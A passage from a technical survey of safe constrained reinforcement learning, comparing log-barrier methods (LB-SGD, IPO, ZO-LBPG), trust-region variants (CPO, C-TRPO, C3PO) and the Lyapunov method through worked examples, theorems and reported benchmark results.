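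Sampling error makes the steps much shorter. Suppose the agent at q = 0.1 runs 100 episodes and ten cross the hazard. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 99% confidence interval of ±0.16, so the lower bound on the margin is negative and the algorithm can't certify any step. With 1,000 episodes and 100 crossings, the interval is ±0.05 and the lower bound is 0.0485. Even if the slope is known exactly, the step size falls from 0.0625 to 0.0147, and q rises only to 0.112.

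These bounds must hold for every constraint at every update. If each fails with probability at most δ, the chance that any of them fails during T updates with m constraints is at most mTδ. To limit this to 5% over 1,000 updates with one constraint, δ must be 0.00005. The width of the confidence intervals is proportional to √log(1/δ), so they become only 1.8 times as wide as they would be for δ = 0.05.

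Usmanova and colleagues also use the algorithm when gradients are unavailable, estimating them by perturbing the parameters in random directions and measuring the resulting differences in value. The perturbed policies must be feasible too, so a similar formula limits the size of the perturbation. They draw the perturbations from a sphere of that radius rather than from the more usual Gaussian, which can occasionally produce one large enough to cross the limit.

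### What the barrier contributes

The proof that LB-SGD keeps policies feasible does not depend on g coming from a barrier. It holds for any step direction, provided that the step obeys the half-margin cap. If the short-path agent ignored the barrier and followed the reward gradient, its policies would be q = 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on, all feasible.

But each of these updates halves the margin, so after ten it is about 0.0001, and the agent would need an enormous batch to certify another step. In this example the agent is at least approaching the best policy. With many parameters, it could instead approach the limit at a poor policy and stall there, because the permitted distance shrinks with the margin. The barrier prevents this by turning the policy away from the limit while the margin is still large enough for it to move.

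Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently accurate estimates, every margin stays above c·η for some constant c. The proof assumes that wherever a policy is close to one or more limits, all of the corresponding costs fall at a rate of at least ℓ along a single direction in parameter space (the extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification). When a margin becomes much smaller than η, the barrier terms of the nearby constraints dominate the gradient. The resulting update cannot reduce the product of the nearby margins, so they cannot all keep shrinking.

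If the costs are convex functions of the parameters, the direction towards any strictly feasible point is an escape direction. Expected cost is generally not convex in a policy's parameters, so in a CMDP the existence of an escape direction has to be assumed. A single constraint can't conflict with another, but its gradient could still vanish near the limit. If expected cost had a plateau just below d, no direction would reduce it at the required rate. Usmanova and colleagues and Ni and Kamgarpour both treat the assumption as automatic when there is only one constraint, which is slightly too strong.

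The constant c = ½ (ℓ/(4L(2m + 1)))^m is small. Even if ℓ equals L, it is 1/24 for one constraint and about 1/44,000 for three. These are worst-case figures. With exact gradients, the short-path agent settles at a margin of η itself.

Ni and Kamgarpour show that, even without escape directions, accurate enough gradients keep the barrier objective from falling below its starting value. Since rewards are bounded, η log(margin) then has a fixed lower bound, and the margin stays above a quantity of order exp(−1/η). For η = 0.05 this is e^−20, or about two billionths. The batch size in their theorem grows as exp(4/η), which is e^80 for the same η, so the guarantee has no practical value.

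Their worked example is less extreme. The task is to minimize y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. The feasible region narrows to a sharp point at the origin, which is also the best solution. The constraint gradients are opposed there, so no direction leads away from both limits. For η = 0.01, the barrier optimum has a smallest margin of 0.00016, about sixty times less than η. Replacing the cubes with higher odd powers makes the margin shrink as a higher power of η. The example therefore shows that margins can be smaller than any fixed power of η, but not that they become exponentially small, which is only the worst case the proof allows.

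### From feasible steps to a near-optimal policy

The number of episodes per update depends mainly on the margin. An error in the estimated margin changes the barrier gradient by roughly η‖∇J_C‖ × error / margin². The error itself falls as 1/√n. To estimate the barrier gradient to within ε, the agent therefore needs

n ∝ η² / (ε² × margin⁴)

episodes, and halving the margin means sixteen times as many. If the margin is of order η and the gradient must also be accurate to order η, the batch size grows as η^−4.

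For general non-convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues show that LB-SGD needs on the order of η^−3 updates, and so η^−7 samples in total, to reach an approximately stationary point, which may be far from optimal. For strongly convex problems, they reduce the total to about η^−5 samples by running LB-SGD in stages with a decreasing η, which follows the central path as the textbook barrier method does.

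Ni and Kamgarpour apply LB-SGD with a fixed η to CMDPs and get a stronger result. They assume:

- a known starting policy with some margin in every constraint
- bounds on the first and second derivatives of log π with respect to θ, from which they calculate the smoothness constants
- an escape direction near the limits
- a policy class that is rich enough and whose policies stay random enough.

The last assumption gives the inequality in the previous section, which limits the loss of reward to mη plus terms for the length of the barrier gradient and the richness of the class. A policy far from the best one must therefore have a long barrier gradient, so the next update makes good progress. Each update closes a fraction of the reward gap proportional to η², apart from errors of order η and the richness term. The number of updates therefore grows as η^−2 and, with a batch size of η^−4, the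 total number of samples grows as η^−6, both up to a logarithm.

They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training is feasible and the last policy's return falls short of the best feasible return by at most about ε, plus a term that vanishes when the policy class is rich enough. This takes Õ(ε^−6) samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The return bound holds for the last policy, not just for a mixture of all the policies in the run. Several competing methods require a simulator that can start an episode from any chosen state, but this algorithm does not.

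Reducing η from 0.05 to 0.02 would raise the short-path agent's reward by 0.03, but at these rates it would require 39 times as many episodes per update and 244 times as many in total. Ni and Kamgarpour compare their rate with the Õ(ε^−4) of a method that guarantees only zero average violation, and attribute the difference to safe exploration.

The theorem requires too many samples to be a practical guide to choosing a batch size. The full expression for the number of samples also contains the factor (1 − γ)^−(10 + 12m), which alone is 10^44 with one constraint (m = 1) and a discount factor of 0.99. Practical versions of LB-SGD use far smaller batches, so the theorem does not cover them.

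### LB-SGD in practice

Usmanova and colleagues also modify the algorithm for practical use. When an estimated margin falls below a small positive floor, they divide by the floor instead. If the short-path agent has η = 0.05 and a floor of 0.01, a batch with 21 crossings gives a multiplier of 5 instead of −5, so the update moves the policy away from the limit. OmniSafe's cap on the penalty weight has much the same effect.

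This is sensible, but it departs from the theorem, which relies on batches large enough to keep the estimated margin positive. If the lower confidence bound is negative, the theoretical rule permits no step. In the paper's notation, the confidence bound starts from the same floored estimate, so the floor can also raise the bound above the true margin, in which case the half-margin guarantee no longer holds.

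Their main reinforcement-learning experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal area while avoiding obstacles. The policy receives only camera images and has about 588,400 parameters. The researchers built on LAMBDA, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on trajectories generated by that model. LAMBDA normally handles the cost limit with an augmented Lagrangian, a variant of the multiplier method with an extra penalty term. The researchers replaced the augmented Lagrangian with LB-SGD.

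To get a feasible starting policy, each robot was first trained on an easier task with a larger goal area. Training then continued with a smaller goal. A check before this further training confirmed that the transferred policies met the cost limit on the harder task, though with lower reward. The experiment covered three robots, with five random seeds each.

The LB-SGD policies stayed within the cost limit after the task changed. Under the augmented Lagrangian, costs rose rapidly for all three robots because the algorithm had to learn a new value for its multiplier, though it eventually reached slightly higher reward than LB-SGD. CPO, trained separately on each task, failed to meet the limit on any of them, even after 10 million steps, or 100 million for the most complex robot.

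This is good evidence that a barrier can keep a large policy feasible when a task changes, which is when a learned multiplier is out of date. It does not test the theorem because, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge, errors in LAMBDA's learned model bias its estimates, and the estimates do not satisfy the theorem's noise assumptions. If the model underestimates a policy's cost, the confidence bound will too. The comparison also begins only once a feasible policy is available.

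Safe Bayesian optimisation is an alternative with similar guarantees. It fits a probabilistic model to the objective and constraints, but the computation it needs generally grows quickly with the number of parameters. On a test function with 20 parameters, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds, while LineBO, a Bayesian method designed for higher dimensions, took 1,038 seconds. However, Bayesian methods can find a global optimum, while LB-SGD may stop at a local one.

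Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a much smaller problem, a 6 × 6 grid in which an agent must reach a rewarded cell. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and in another direction otherwise. It incurs a cost of 10 each time it visits either of two regions, and the discounted total for each region has a limit of 2. Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with IPO and RPG-PD, running each algorithm ten times. RPG-PD is a Lagrangian method that guarantees only that its last policy is feasible.

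| Algorithm | Step size | Trajectories per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LB-SGD | calculated from samples | 3,000 | about 0.02 from the limit after 4,000 updates |
| IPO | fixed by hand at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 | 3,000 | fastest, and closest to the best reward, when well tuned |
| RPG-PD | set from theory, with other parameters tuned | 800 | still about 0.5 from the limit after 4,000 updates |

All three methods kept their policies feasible in the reported comparison, but IPO and RPG-PD did so only when their step sizes were small enough. IPO's better result shows how cautious the LB-SGD rule is. But finding a good fixed step requires trial runs, which carry the same risk of violations as the search for IPO's t. RPG-PD was set to aim for a margin of 0.1, which accounts for only a small part of its distance from the limit.

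LB-SGD also needs preparation. Its smoothness constants are easy to calculate for the simple policies in this experiment but have to be estimated from trajectories for others. Ni and Kamgarpour also chose the batch size of 3,000 trajectories by measuring the error of the gradient and step size at several distances from the limit, in batches of 100 to 3,000. They used η = 0.01, so η^−4 was a hundred million. When batches were too small, the calculated step sizes tended to be shorter and noisier, and the shorter steps partly compensated for the poor data.

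It does not compensate completely. Ni and Kamgarpour report that estimation errors can occasionally cause any of the three algorithms, including LB-SGD, to produce an infeasible policy. When this happened in their experiments, they returned to an earlier policy, collected more samples and took a smaller step. This safeguard is reasonable, but it acts only after a violation. Their plots show the median and the 10th to 90th percentile range over ten runs, which can hide an isolated bad step.

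### Reach-avoid tasks

*A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends the method to a different kind of limit. With at least a given probability, a system must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe state. It should earn as much reward as possible while meeting this requirement. For example, a delivery vehicle might have to arrive without a collision in at least 99% of its journeys and otherwise travel as fast as it can.

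The difficulty is that the best action can depend on the past. In one of their examples, the system randomly passes through a safe state in half of the episodes and an unsafe one in the other half. Both routes then lead to the same choice between two actions. One action reaches the goal but earns no reward, while the other earns a reward of 1 but misses the goal. The required success probability is 0.4.

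A policy that sees only the current state has to choose the goal with probability 0.8 in every episode. It succeeds in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of episodes and earns an average reward of 0.2. (The paper's figure is 0.1, but this policy takes the rewarded action in a fifth of all episodes.) A policy that remembers the route can always take the reward after the unsafe route, because the episode has already failed, and choose the goal with probability 0.8 after the safe route. It also succeeds in 40% of episodes, but its average reward is 0.6.

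The solution is to add a flag to the state that records whether the episode has already failed, has already succeeded or is still undecided. A policy that sees the state and the flag needs no other memory, and the constraint depends only on the flag's final value. If a failed episode has a cost of 1 and a successful one has a cost of 0, J_C is the probability of failure and d is the highest failure rate allowed. The problem is then a CMDP with a fixed number of steps, which a log-barrier policy gradient can handle.

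This approach assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists, that the set of actions is compact, and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The learner needs no model of the system, only trajectories that show whether each attempt succeeded. Under further assumptions, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the policy parameters converge to their optimal values and that the success rate stays above the required level throughout learning, with high probability.

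Their example also shows a side effect of defining safety as a success rate. Once an episode has failed, the constraint no longer discourages further damage in that episode. If that damage matters, the designer has to give it a separate cost.

### Learning from human judgements

In all the methods so far, the agent observes its rewards and costs as numbers. Chen and colleagues adapt the log barrier to a setting where the agent receives only yes-or-no judgements from people. In their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, people judge which of two trajectories is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single trajectory is harmless enough. For a language model, a trajectory is a conversation or a response.

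The third question gives the margin. Chen and colleagues assume that the probability of a "yes" is a known, increasing function of how far the trajectory is inside the harmlessness threshold. The usual choice is the logistic function. If seven of ten evaluators judge a response harmless, inverting this function gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Averaging these values over many trajectories gives the estimated margin. If evaluators are systematically more lenient than the assumed function, every estimate is too high, and an infeasible policy can appear feasible.

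When all evaluators give the same verdict, inverting the frequency gives an infinite value. Earlier methods avoid this by cutting off extreme frequencies before inverting them, while Chen and colleagues extend the inverse function with a straight line at each end. Their change reduces the systematic error with M evaluators from order 1/√M to order 1/M, and the remaining random error averages out over trajectories. The algorithm then computes the barrier gradient from a lower confidence bound on the margin, which pushes the policy away from the limit more strongly than the estimate alone would.

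To estimate gradients, the algorithm slightly perturbs the policy's parameters in a random direction, runs the original and perturbed policies, and asks evaluators to compare the results. Both runs use the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions. When the perturbation is small, most pairs of runs never differ, which greatly reduces noise in the comparison. This reduction matters because the estimator divides by the size of the perturbation, which magnifies any noise.

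Earlier work estimated the gradient for each update from a single random direction. These estimates are correct on average over many updates, but any one of them can point far from the true gradient. ZO-LBPG needs each estimate to be reliable because it must keep every policy feasible, so it draws a new direction for each pair and averages over the directions. It then chooses its step size as LB-SGD does, from confidence bounds on the margins and on how fast they change.

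Like LB-SGD, ZO-LBPG must start from a policy with a known margin and needs smoothness bounds and escape directions. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a policy with P parameters, it needs Õ(ε^−6 + P³ε^−5) trajectories and Õ(ε^−8 + P⁵ε^−7) human judgements. They note that the leading terms, ε^−6 and ε^−8, do not depend on P, and that ε^−6 matches the rate for observed rewards and costs.

These terms dominate only when ε is extremely small. For trajectories, ε must be below P^−3, which is one billionth for a policy with 1,000 parameters. For human judgements, it must be below P^−5. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, the first term for human judgements is 10^8 and the second is 10^22. Language models have far more than 1,000 parameters, so the theorem does not explain why the method kept its margin positive in the language-model experiment.

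## Putting the barrier into the bound on each policy change: C-TRPO and C3PO

IPO and LB-SGD add the barrier to the objective, so the best policy under that objective stays some margin below the cost limit however long training lasts. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) leaves the objective alone and puts the barrier into the trust region, in an algorithm called Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO). It modifies TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, which looks for the best policy within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. C-TRPO adds a second term to this divergence that makes policies near the cost limit count as far away.

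### A distance that grows near the limit

The KL divergence does not depend on cost. For the short-path agent, whose limit is q = 0.2, moving from q = 0.1 to 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.012, and moving from 0.1 to 0.19 gives 0.037. The divergence keeps growing smoothly as the new q passes 0.2.

The extra term starts from a convex function φ of the margin. If the current policy has margin x and the new one has margin y, the term is

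D(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

This is the gap between φ at the new margin and the tangent to φ at the old one, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. It is zero when the margin stays the same and positive otherwise. For the log barrier, φ(x) = −log x and φ′(x) = −1/x, so

D(y, x) = y/x − 1 − log(y/x)

From a margin of 0.1, moving to 0.05 gives a distance of 0.5 − 1 + 0.693, or about 0.19. Moving to 0.01 gives 0.1 − 1 + 2.303, or about 1.40, and the distance to the limit is infinite. A step of the same size away from the limit gives a smaller distance than a step towards it, so widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.15 gives only about 0.09.

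C-TRPO's trust region contains every policy for which the KL divergence plus β·D is at most a radius δ. The parameter β sets the weight of the barrier, and each cost limit adds its own term. Since D is infinite at the limit, the region excludes all infeasible policies whatever the radius, provided the costs are known exactly.

In their experiments, however, Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x, because it performed better than the logarithm. The divergence is then y log(y/x) − y + x. If the current policy has a margin of 0.1, the divergence is 0.015 for a new policy with a margin of 0.05, 0.067 for a margin of 0.01, and only 0.1 as the margin reaches zero. It is therefore finite right up to the limit, and the paper defines it as infinite beyond that. The region still excludes policies whose estimated cost exceeds d, but it can include policies with almost no margin.

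Suppose the agent has a margin of 0.01, with β = 1 and δ = 0.02. Under the log barrier, one update can reduce the margin to about 0.008. With x log x, one update can use up practically all of the margin. The x log x divergence also depends on the units of cost, since multiplying every cost by 100 multiplies the divergence by 100, whereas the log-barrier divergence depends only on the ratio of the margins before and after the update.

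The idealised algorithm in the paper's theory puts the two margins in the order D(x, y), which makes the distance to the limit infinite for both barriers. The implementation reverses the order, which makes no difference for very small steps but does for larger ones.

### Why there is no standing loss of reward

A barrier added to the objective pushes the policy away from the cost limit even when the policy is not moving. The divergence D does not, because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy. The policy can still move in any direction that raises J_R, and the barrier in D only limits how far it can move in one update.

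If we ignore the KL term and limit the log-barrier term to 0.193 per update, the short-path agent can halve its margin each time, going through 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. It approaches q = 0.2 without reaching it, whereas IPO's barrier objective would stop it at 0.2 − η. A larger β slows the approach but doesn't change where it ends.

The new distance also changes the direction of an update. For small steps, the implementation approximates the divergence by a quadratic function with the matrix

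H = H_KL + β φ″(margin) ∇J_C ∇J_Cᵀ

where H_KL is the matrix for the KL divergence alone and φ″ is 1/margin² for the log barrier or 1/margin for x log x. The second term penalises only movement that changes the cost. For example, take a policy with two parameters that raise reward equally, where only the first raises cost. Let H_KL be the identity matrix, β be 1 and the slope of the cost be 1. TRPO would move both parameters by the same amount. With the log barrier and a margin of 0.1, the second moves 101 times as far as the first, so the policy travels almost parallel to the limit. This reduces the risk of stalling at a poor policy near the limit.

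### What the theory guarantees

If the algorithm could compute the divergence exactly, every policy after a strictly feasible starting policy would also be feasible. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps, where training becomes a continuous flow, the policy never leaves the feasible set and its return converges to the best feasible return. If several policies are optimal, the flow ends at the one closest to the starting policy in the new distance, which reaches as few of the cost limits as optimality allows.

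The short-path agent shows how both can hold. With the log barrier, β = 1 and no KL term, its margin after time t is 1/(10 + t) if it starts at 0.1. The margin is 0.05 at t = 10 and 0.01 at t = 90, and it never reaches zero. The agent's policy at time t is also the one that maximises J_R minus 1/t times the distance from the starting policy. Training therefore follows a central path along which the barrier's weight shrinks without a schedule for η.

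These theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, exact gradients, and a parametrisation that can represent every policy and whose Jacobian has maximal rank everywhere. A table with a softmax for each state qualifies, but a neural network of ordinary size may not. Milosevic and colleagues infer that C-TRPO's policies stay feasible if the radius is small enough and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. They do not calculate how small or how accurate, and they say that they have not analysed finite samples. The theorem for LB-SGD does state how many samples are enough, though its numbers are impractical. The claim of constraint satisfaction throughout training in the abstract of *Embedding Safety into RL* therefore applies to the exact algorithm, not to the one used in the experiments.

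### CPO and the error of a local estimate

C-TRPO's closest relative is CPO, which measures distance by the KL divergence alone and cuts away the part of the trust region where the estimated cost is over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, estimate the cost of a new policy π from data collected with the current policy π_k:

estimated J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + A_C(π)

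The cost advantage A_C(π) measures how much more cost π's actions would incur than π_k's, averaged over the states that π_k visits. The estimate is correct to first order, but it does not account for the new policy visiting different states.

A variation on the example shows the resulting error. Suppose the agent has to pass two gates to reach the hazard, passes each with probability q, and incurs a cost of 1 only if it passes both. Then J_C = q². At q = 0.4 the cost is 0.16, and CPO estimates the cost after a change of Δ in q as 0.16 + 0.8Δ. With a limit of d = 0.2, CPO can raise q to 0.45, where the estimated cost is exactly 0.2. The true cost is 0.2025, because the agent now reaches the second gate in 45% of episodes instead of the 40% assumed in the estimate. The new policy exceeds the limit even though the agent had perfect information about the old one. Milosevic and colleagues' claim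 that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction with unlimited samples is therefore too strong.

C-TRPO uses the same estimate but stops short of the limit. If it halves the estimated margin, q rises to 0.425 and the true cost is 0.1806, which is still within the limit because the unused margin is larger than the error in the estimate.

Achiam and colleagues prove that a CPO update exceeds the limit by at most

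√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is a worst-case bound, and it can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it permits an excess of 140, which is useless for a cost limit of 25. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes CPO as bounding the size of violations at each step. C-TRPO has a similar bound. It replaces d with the estimated cost of the new policy, and δ with the part of the radius that the barrier term has not used. Both changes tighten the bound, but it still allows violations.

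Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy feasible by adding a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence to the estimated cost. They reject it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1. Their practical algorithm uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. With one constraint, the resulting problem can be solved exactly, which gives a new multiplier at every update instead of one accumulated from past violations. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

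They tested CPO on the circle and apple-gathering tasks that Liu and colleagues later used for IPO. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. They ran five seeds for the point mass and ten for each of the others. CPO brought the average cost close to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot the limit. On the ant's circle task, the Lagrangian method's cost jumped around update 350, when the ant learned to run.

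But holding the cost at the limit leaves no room for error. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues therefore tightened the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors in the true cost. The added term also provides a margin, but the designer has to build it into the cost function.

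### When the estimated cost is over the limit

C-TRPO has to estimate the margin and the cost advantage from samples, and unlike LB-SGD it uses the estimates themselves, without a lower confidence bound. If the true margin is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.1, a step that seems to halve the margin in the short-path example uses all of it. Training may also begin with an infeasible policy, for which the barrier term is undefined. Each update therefore has two possible forms:

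1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost and the reward and cost advantages.
2. If the estimated cost is within the limit, take a TRPO step to raise reward, using the new distance.
3. If it is over the limit, take a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the ordinary KL trust region allows.

CPO has a similar recovery step, which it uses when no policy in its trust region appears feasible. C-TRPO adds hysteresis, so recovery ends at a lower cost than the one that triggered it. In the experiments, recovery began when the cost exceeded d and continued until it fell to 0.8d. Without hysteresis, a policy that started outside the feasible set could get stuck just inside the limit, where the barrier allows hardly any movement towards higher cost. Recovery starts only after a violation, so it limits how long violations last but doesn't prevent them.

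### Violations measured with C-TRPO

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Four of the tasks reward movement and assign a cost to high speed. The other four reward navigating or moving objects and assign a cost to unsafe states. They ran each method for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. They also recorded the *summed violation*, which is the sum of only the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit.

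| Task | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO final cost | C-TRPO summed violation | CPO reward | CPO final cost | CPO summed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 | 20.0 | 105 | 2,824 | 23.1 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 | 12.2 | 186 | 5,570 | 16.2 | 117 |
| Hopper | 1,669 | 20.4 | 1,056 | 1,696 | 25.7 | 3,568 |
| CarButton | 1.0 | 36.8 | 6,300 | 1.1 | 33.5 | 6,067 |
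| PointGoal | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 |
| PointPush | 0.9 | 27.1 | 2,626 | 0.7 | 28.9 | 2,701 |

C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO and cut the summed violation by more than two thirds on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and by a third on RacecarCircle. On the other four tasks, the violation was about the same or slightly higher. The paper's claim that C-TRPO is safe at the end of training refers to an average over all the tasks. C-TRPO's mean final cost was over the limit on CarButton, PointGoal and PointPush.

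C-TRPO's summed violation was positive on all eight tasks, whereas it would be zero for a method that kept every policy feasible. Part of the violation may come from infeasible starting policies or from noise in the cost estimates.

An ablation supports the claim that the new distance helps. Hysteresis reduced violations for both CPO and C-TRPO, but C-TRPO without it still had a lower summed violation than CPO with it. On the Ant task, adding more random noise to C-TRPO's estimates of future cost led to more violations. Raising β up to 1 made the policy more cautious on this task without reducing reward, but higher values reduced reward.

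P3O, a 2022 baseline by Linrui Zhang and colleagues, had far fewer violations on several tasks. It uses PPO with a penalty that is zero until the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Its summed violation was 11 on Ant, 14 on Hopper and zero on Humanoid, with rewards within about 2% of C-TRPO's. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O sacrifices reward for safety. It did earn much less than C-TRPO on RacecarCircle (0.9 against 30.3) and PointGoal (5.7 against 20.9), but not on the three movement tasks above.

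### C3PO: a cap on the share of the margin

C-TRPO uses the same second-order calculations as TRPO, which scale poorly to large networks. Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization (C3PO), from the same researchers, replaces them with ordinary gradient steps on small batches, as in PPO.

The derivation starts by bounding the KL divergence and the barrier term of the distance separately. For the log barrier, D depends only on the ratio of the new margin to the old, so bounding D is the same as capping the share w of the margin that one update may use. A bound of 0.193 caps w at 0.5, and a bound of about 0.0013 caps it at 0.05. C3PO drops the logarithm and works with w directly, and it removes the restriction on moves away from the limit.

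It then turns the cap into a penalty. If the current margin x is positive, the penalty is

κ · max(0, A_C(π) − w·x)

The penalty is zero while the estimated increase in cost is within the cap, and rises linearly beyond it. If x is negative, the penalty uses x in place of w·x and reaches zero only when the estimated cost is back at the limit, so C3PO needs no separate recovery step. In both cases, C3PO uses a clipped estimate of the cost advantage, like the one PPO uses for reward. With w = 1, the formula is the same as P3O's, and a single update can use the whole margin.

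Unlike a log barrier, this kind of penalty can have exactly the same solution as the constrained problem. For P3O, *CSPO* requires κ to be at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The C3PO theorem states a similar condition, but its proof needs κ to be strictly larger. In the short-path example, where the multiplier is 1, the penalised objective with κ = 2 rises up to the cap and falls beyond it. With κ = 1, it is flat beyond the cap, so policies over the cap score as well as the best one within it.

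With w = 0.05, the short-path agent would take 14 updates to halve its margin and 45 to reduce it to a tenth. The cap moves closer to the limit as the policy's cost does, so there is still no permanent loss of reward. But the theorem applies to the exact solution of each update's problem, and C3PO takes only some gradient steps towards that solution. The penalty's gradient is zero until the estimated cost exceeds the cap, so a gradient step can take the cost past both the cap and the limit.

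### What C3PO's experiments measured

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the same eight tasks, again with five seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They used w = 0.05 and κ = 30.

| Task | C3PO reward | C3PO final cost | P3O reward | P3O final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,122 | 21.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,020 | 27.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,492 | 4.2 |
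| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,633 | 14.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 0.2 | 40.9 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

The paper reports that C3PO consistently earned more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and kept more strictly to the cost limit, but the results in its table are more mixed. On RacecarCircle and PointPush, C3PO earned much more reward than P3O while staying within the limit. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid it earned less, although P3O's final cost on HalfCheetah was over the limit. On PointGoal it earned four times as much as P3O but finished with a cost of 37.9, and on CarButton its cost was more than twice the limit.

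C3PO's final cost on Humanoid and RacecarCircle was far below the limit of 25. In a rerun for this paper, C-TRPO earned a reward of 29.5 on RacecarCircle at a cost of 20.2, compared with C3PO's 25.9 at a cost of 5.0. An algorithm without a standing bias can still earn less reward than the limit allows if it approaches the limit slowly and training stops before it gets there.

The introduction claims "strict feasibility during training", but the results section claims only that C3PO's policies were feasible for most training iterations. The second claim fits the method better, since the penalty is designed to allow infeasible policies and the stated aim is at least approximate feasibility by the end of training. The paper plots costs during training but does not report a summed violation to compare with C-TRPO's, and it leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

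## Turning a trajectory limit into a constraint at each state: the Lyapunov method

Barrier methods control one number for each cost limit, the expected cost J_C of the whole policy. Classical dynamic programming algorithms, however, improve a policy one state at a time, choosing in each state the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later reward. A limit on J_C interferes with this, because the cost that an agent can incur in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the cost it will incur in the others.

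A simple remedy is to divide the limit equally among the time steps. If no episode lasts more than T steps and the starting state has no cost, a policy is feasible whenever the expected cost of the next step is at most d/T in every state. In the short-path example, an episode has two steps. The agent chooses a path at the start, then crosses either the hazard or the long path. With d = 0.2, the rule limits q, the probability of the short path, to 0.1, which is half the best feasible value, and this bound stays fixed.

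The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues also gives each state its own constraint, but derives it from a feasible baseline policy. The constraint can then reflect where that policy incurs cost and how much of the limit it leaves unused.

### From stability to cost limits

Perkins and Barto (2002) had already checked a learning agent state by state in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted the agent to bring a physical system into a target region whatever it did while learning. The designer finds a function L of the state that is positive everywhere outside the target. For a pendulum that has to swing upright, L could be the energy it still lacks. The designer then restricts the agent to actions that either reach the target or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. From a state s, the system must reach the target within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, even if the agent picks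 at random among the permitted actions. If L(s) is 10 and Δ is 0.5, it takes at most 20 steps.

In a random environment, there may be no action that is certain to lower L. Perkins and Barto prove that the system still reaches the target eventually if L has an upper bound and each step has at least some fixed probability of lowering it by Δ. They concede that a suitable L may be difficult to find and that the restriction may exclude better behaviour.

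Their guarantee is about reaching a target and does not involve a cost limit. Chow and colleagues keep the check at each state, but they add the cost incurred there and require L to fall only on average. They also calculate L from the baseline policy, so the designer does not have to invent it.

### The Lyapunov condition

Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state a number that is at least zero, and is zero once the episode has ended. It must satisfy L(s_0) ≤ d at the starting state s_0, and the baseline policy π_B must meet the following condition at every state:

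Σ_a π(a|s) [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

One can read L(s) as an allowance for all the cost from s onwards. The condition requires the expected cost of the current step, plus the expected allowance at the next state, to fit within the present allowance. (If later costs are discounted, γ multiplies L(s′).)

The expected cost still to come from s under the baseline is always one such function. With this choice of L(s), the two sides are equal at every state, and L(s_0) is the baseline's J_C, which is at most d.

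Now take any other policy π that meets the condition at every state. Its first step gives

L(s_0) ≥ E[ c_0 + L(s_1) ]

where c_t is the cost at step t. The condition also holds at s_1, whichever state that turns out to be, so E[c_1 + L(s_2)] can replace E[L(s_1)] without breaking the inequality. After n such substitutions,

L(s_0) ≥ E[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_(n−1) ] + E[ L(s_n) ]

The last term is never negative, so dropping it shows that the expected cost of the first n steps is at most L(s_0). This holds for every n, so J_C(π) ≤ L(s_0) ≤ d, and the policy is feasible.

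The proof holds even when π is far from the baseline, whereas CPO and C-TRPO rely on a cost estimate that is accurate only near the current policy. However, the proof requires the exact L and the exact transition probabilities.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a feasible policy can fail it. The allowance at a rarely visited state can be much larger than d.

### The auxiliary cost

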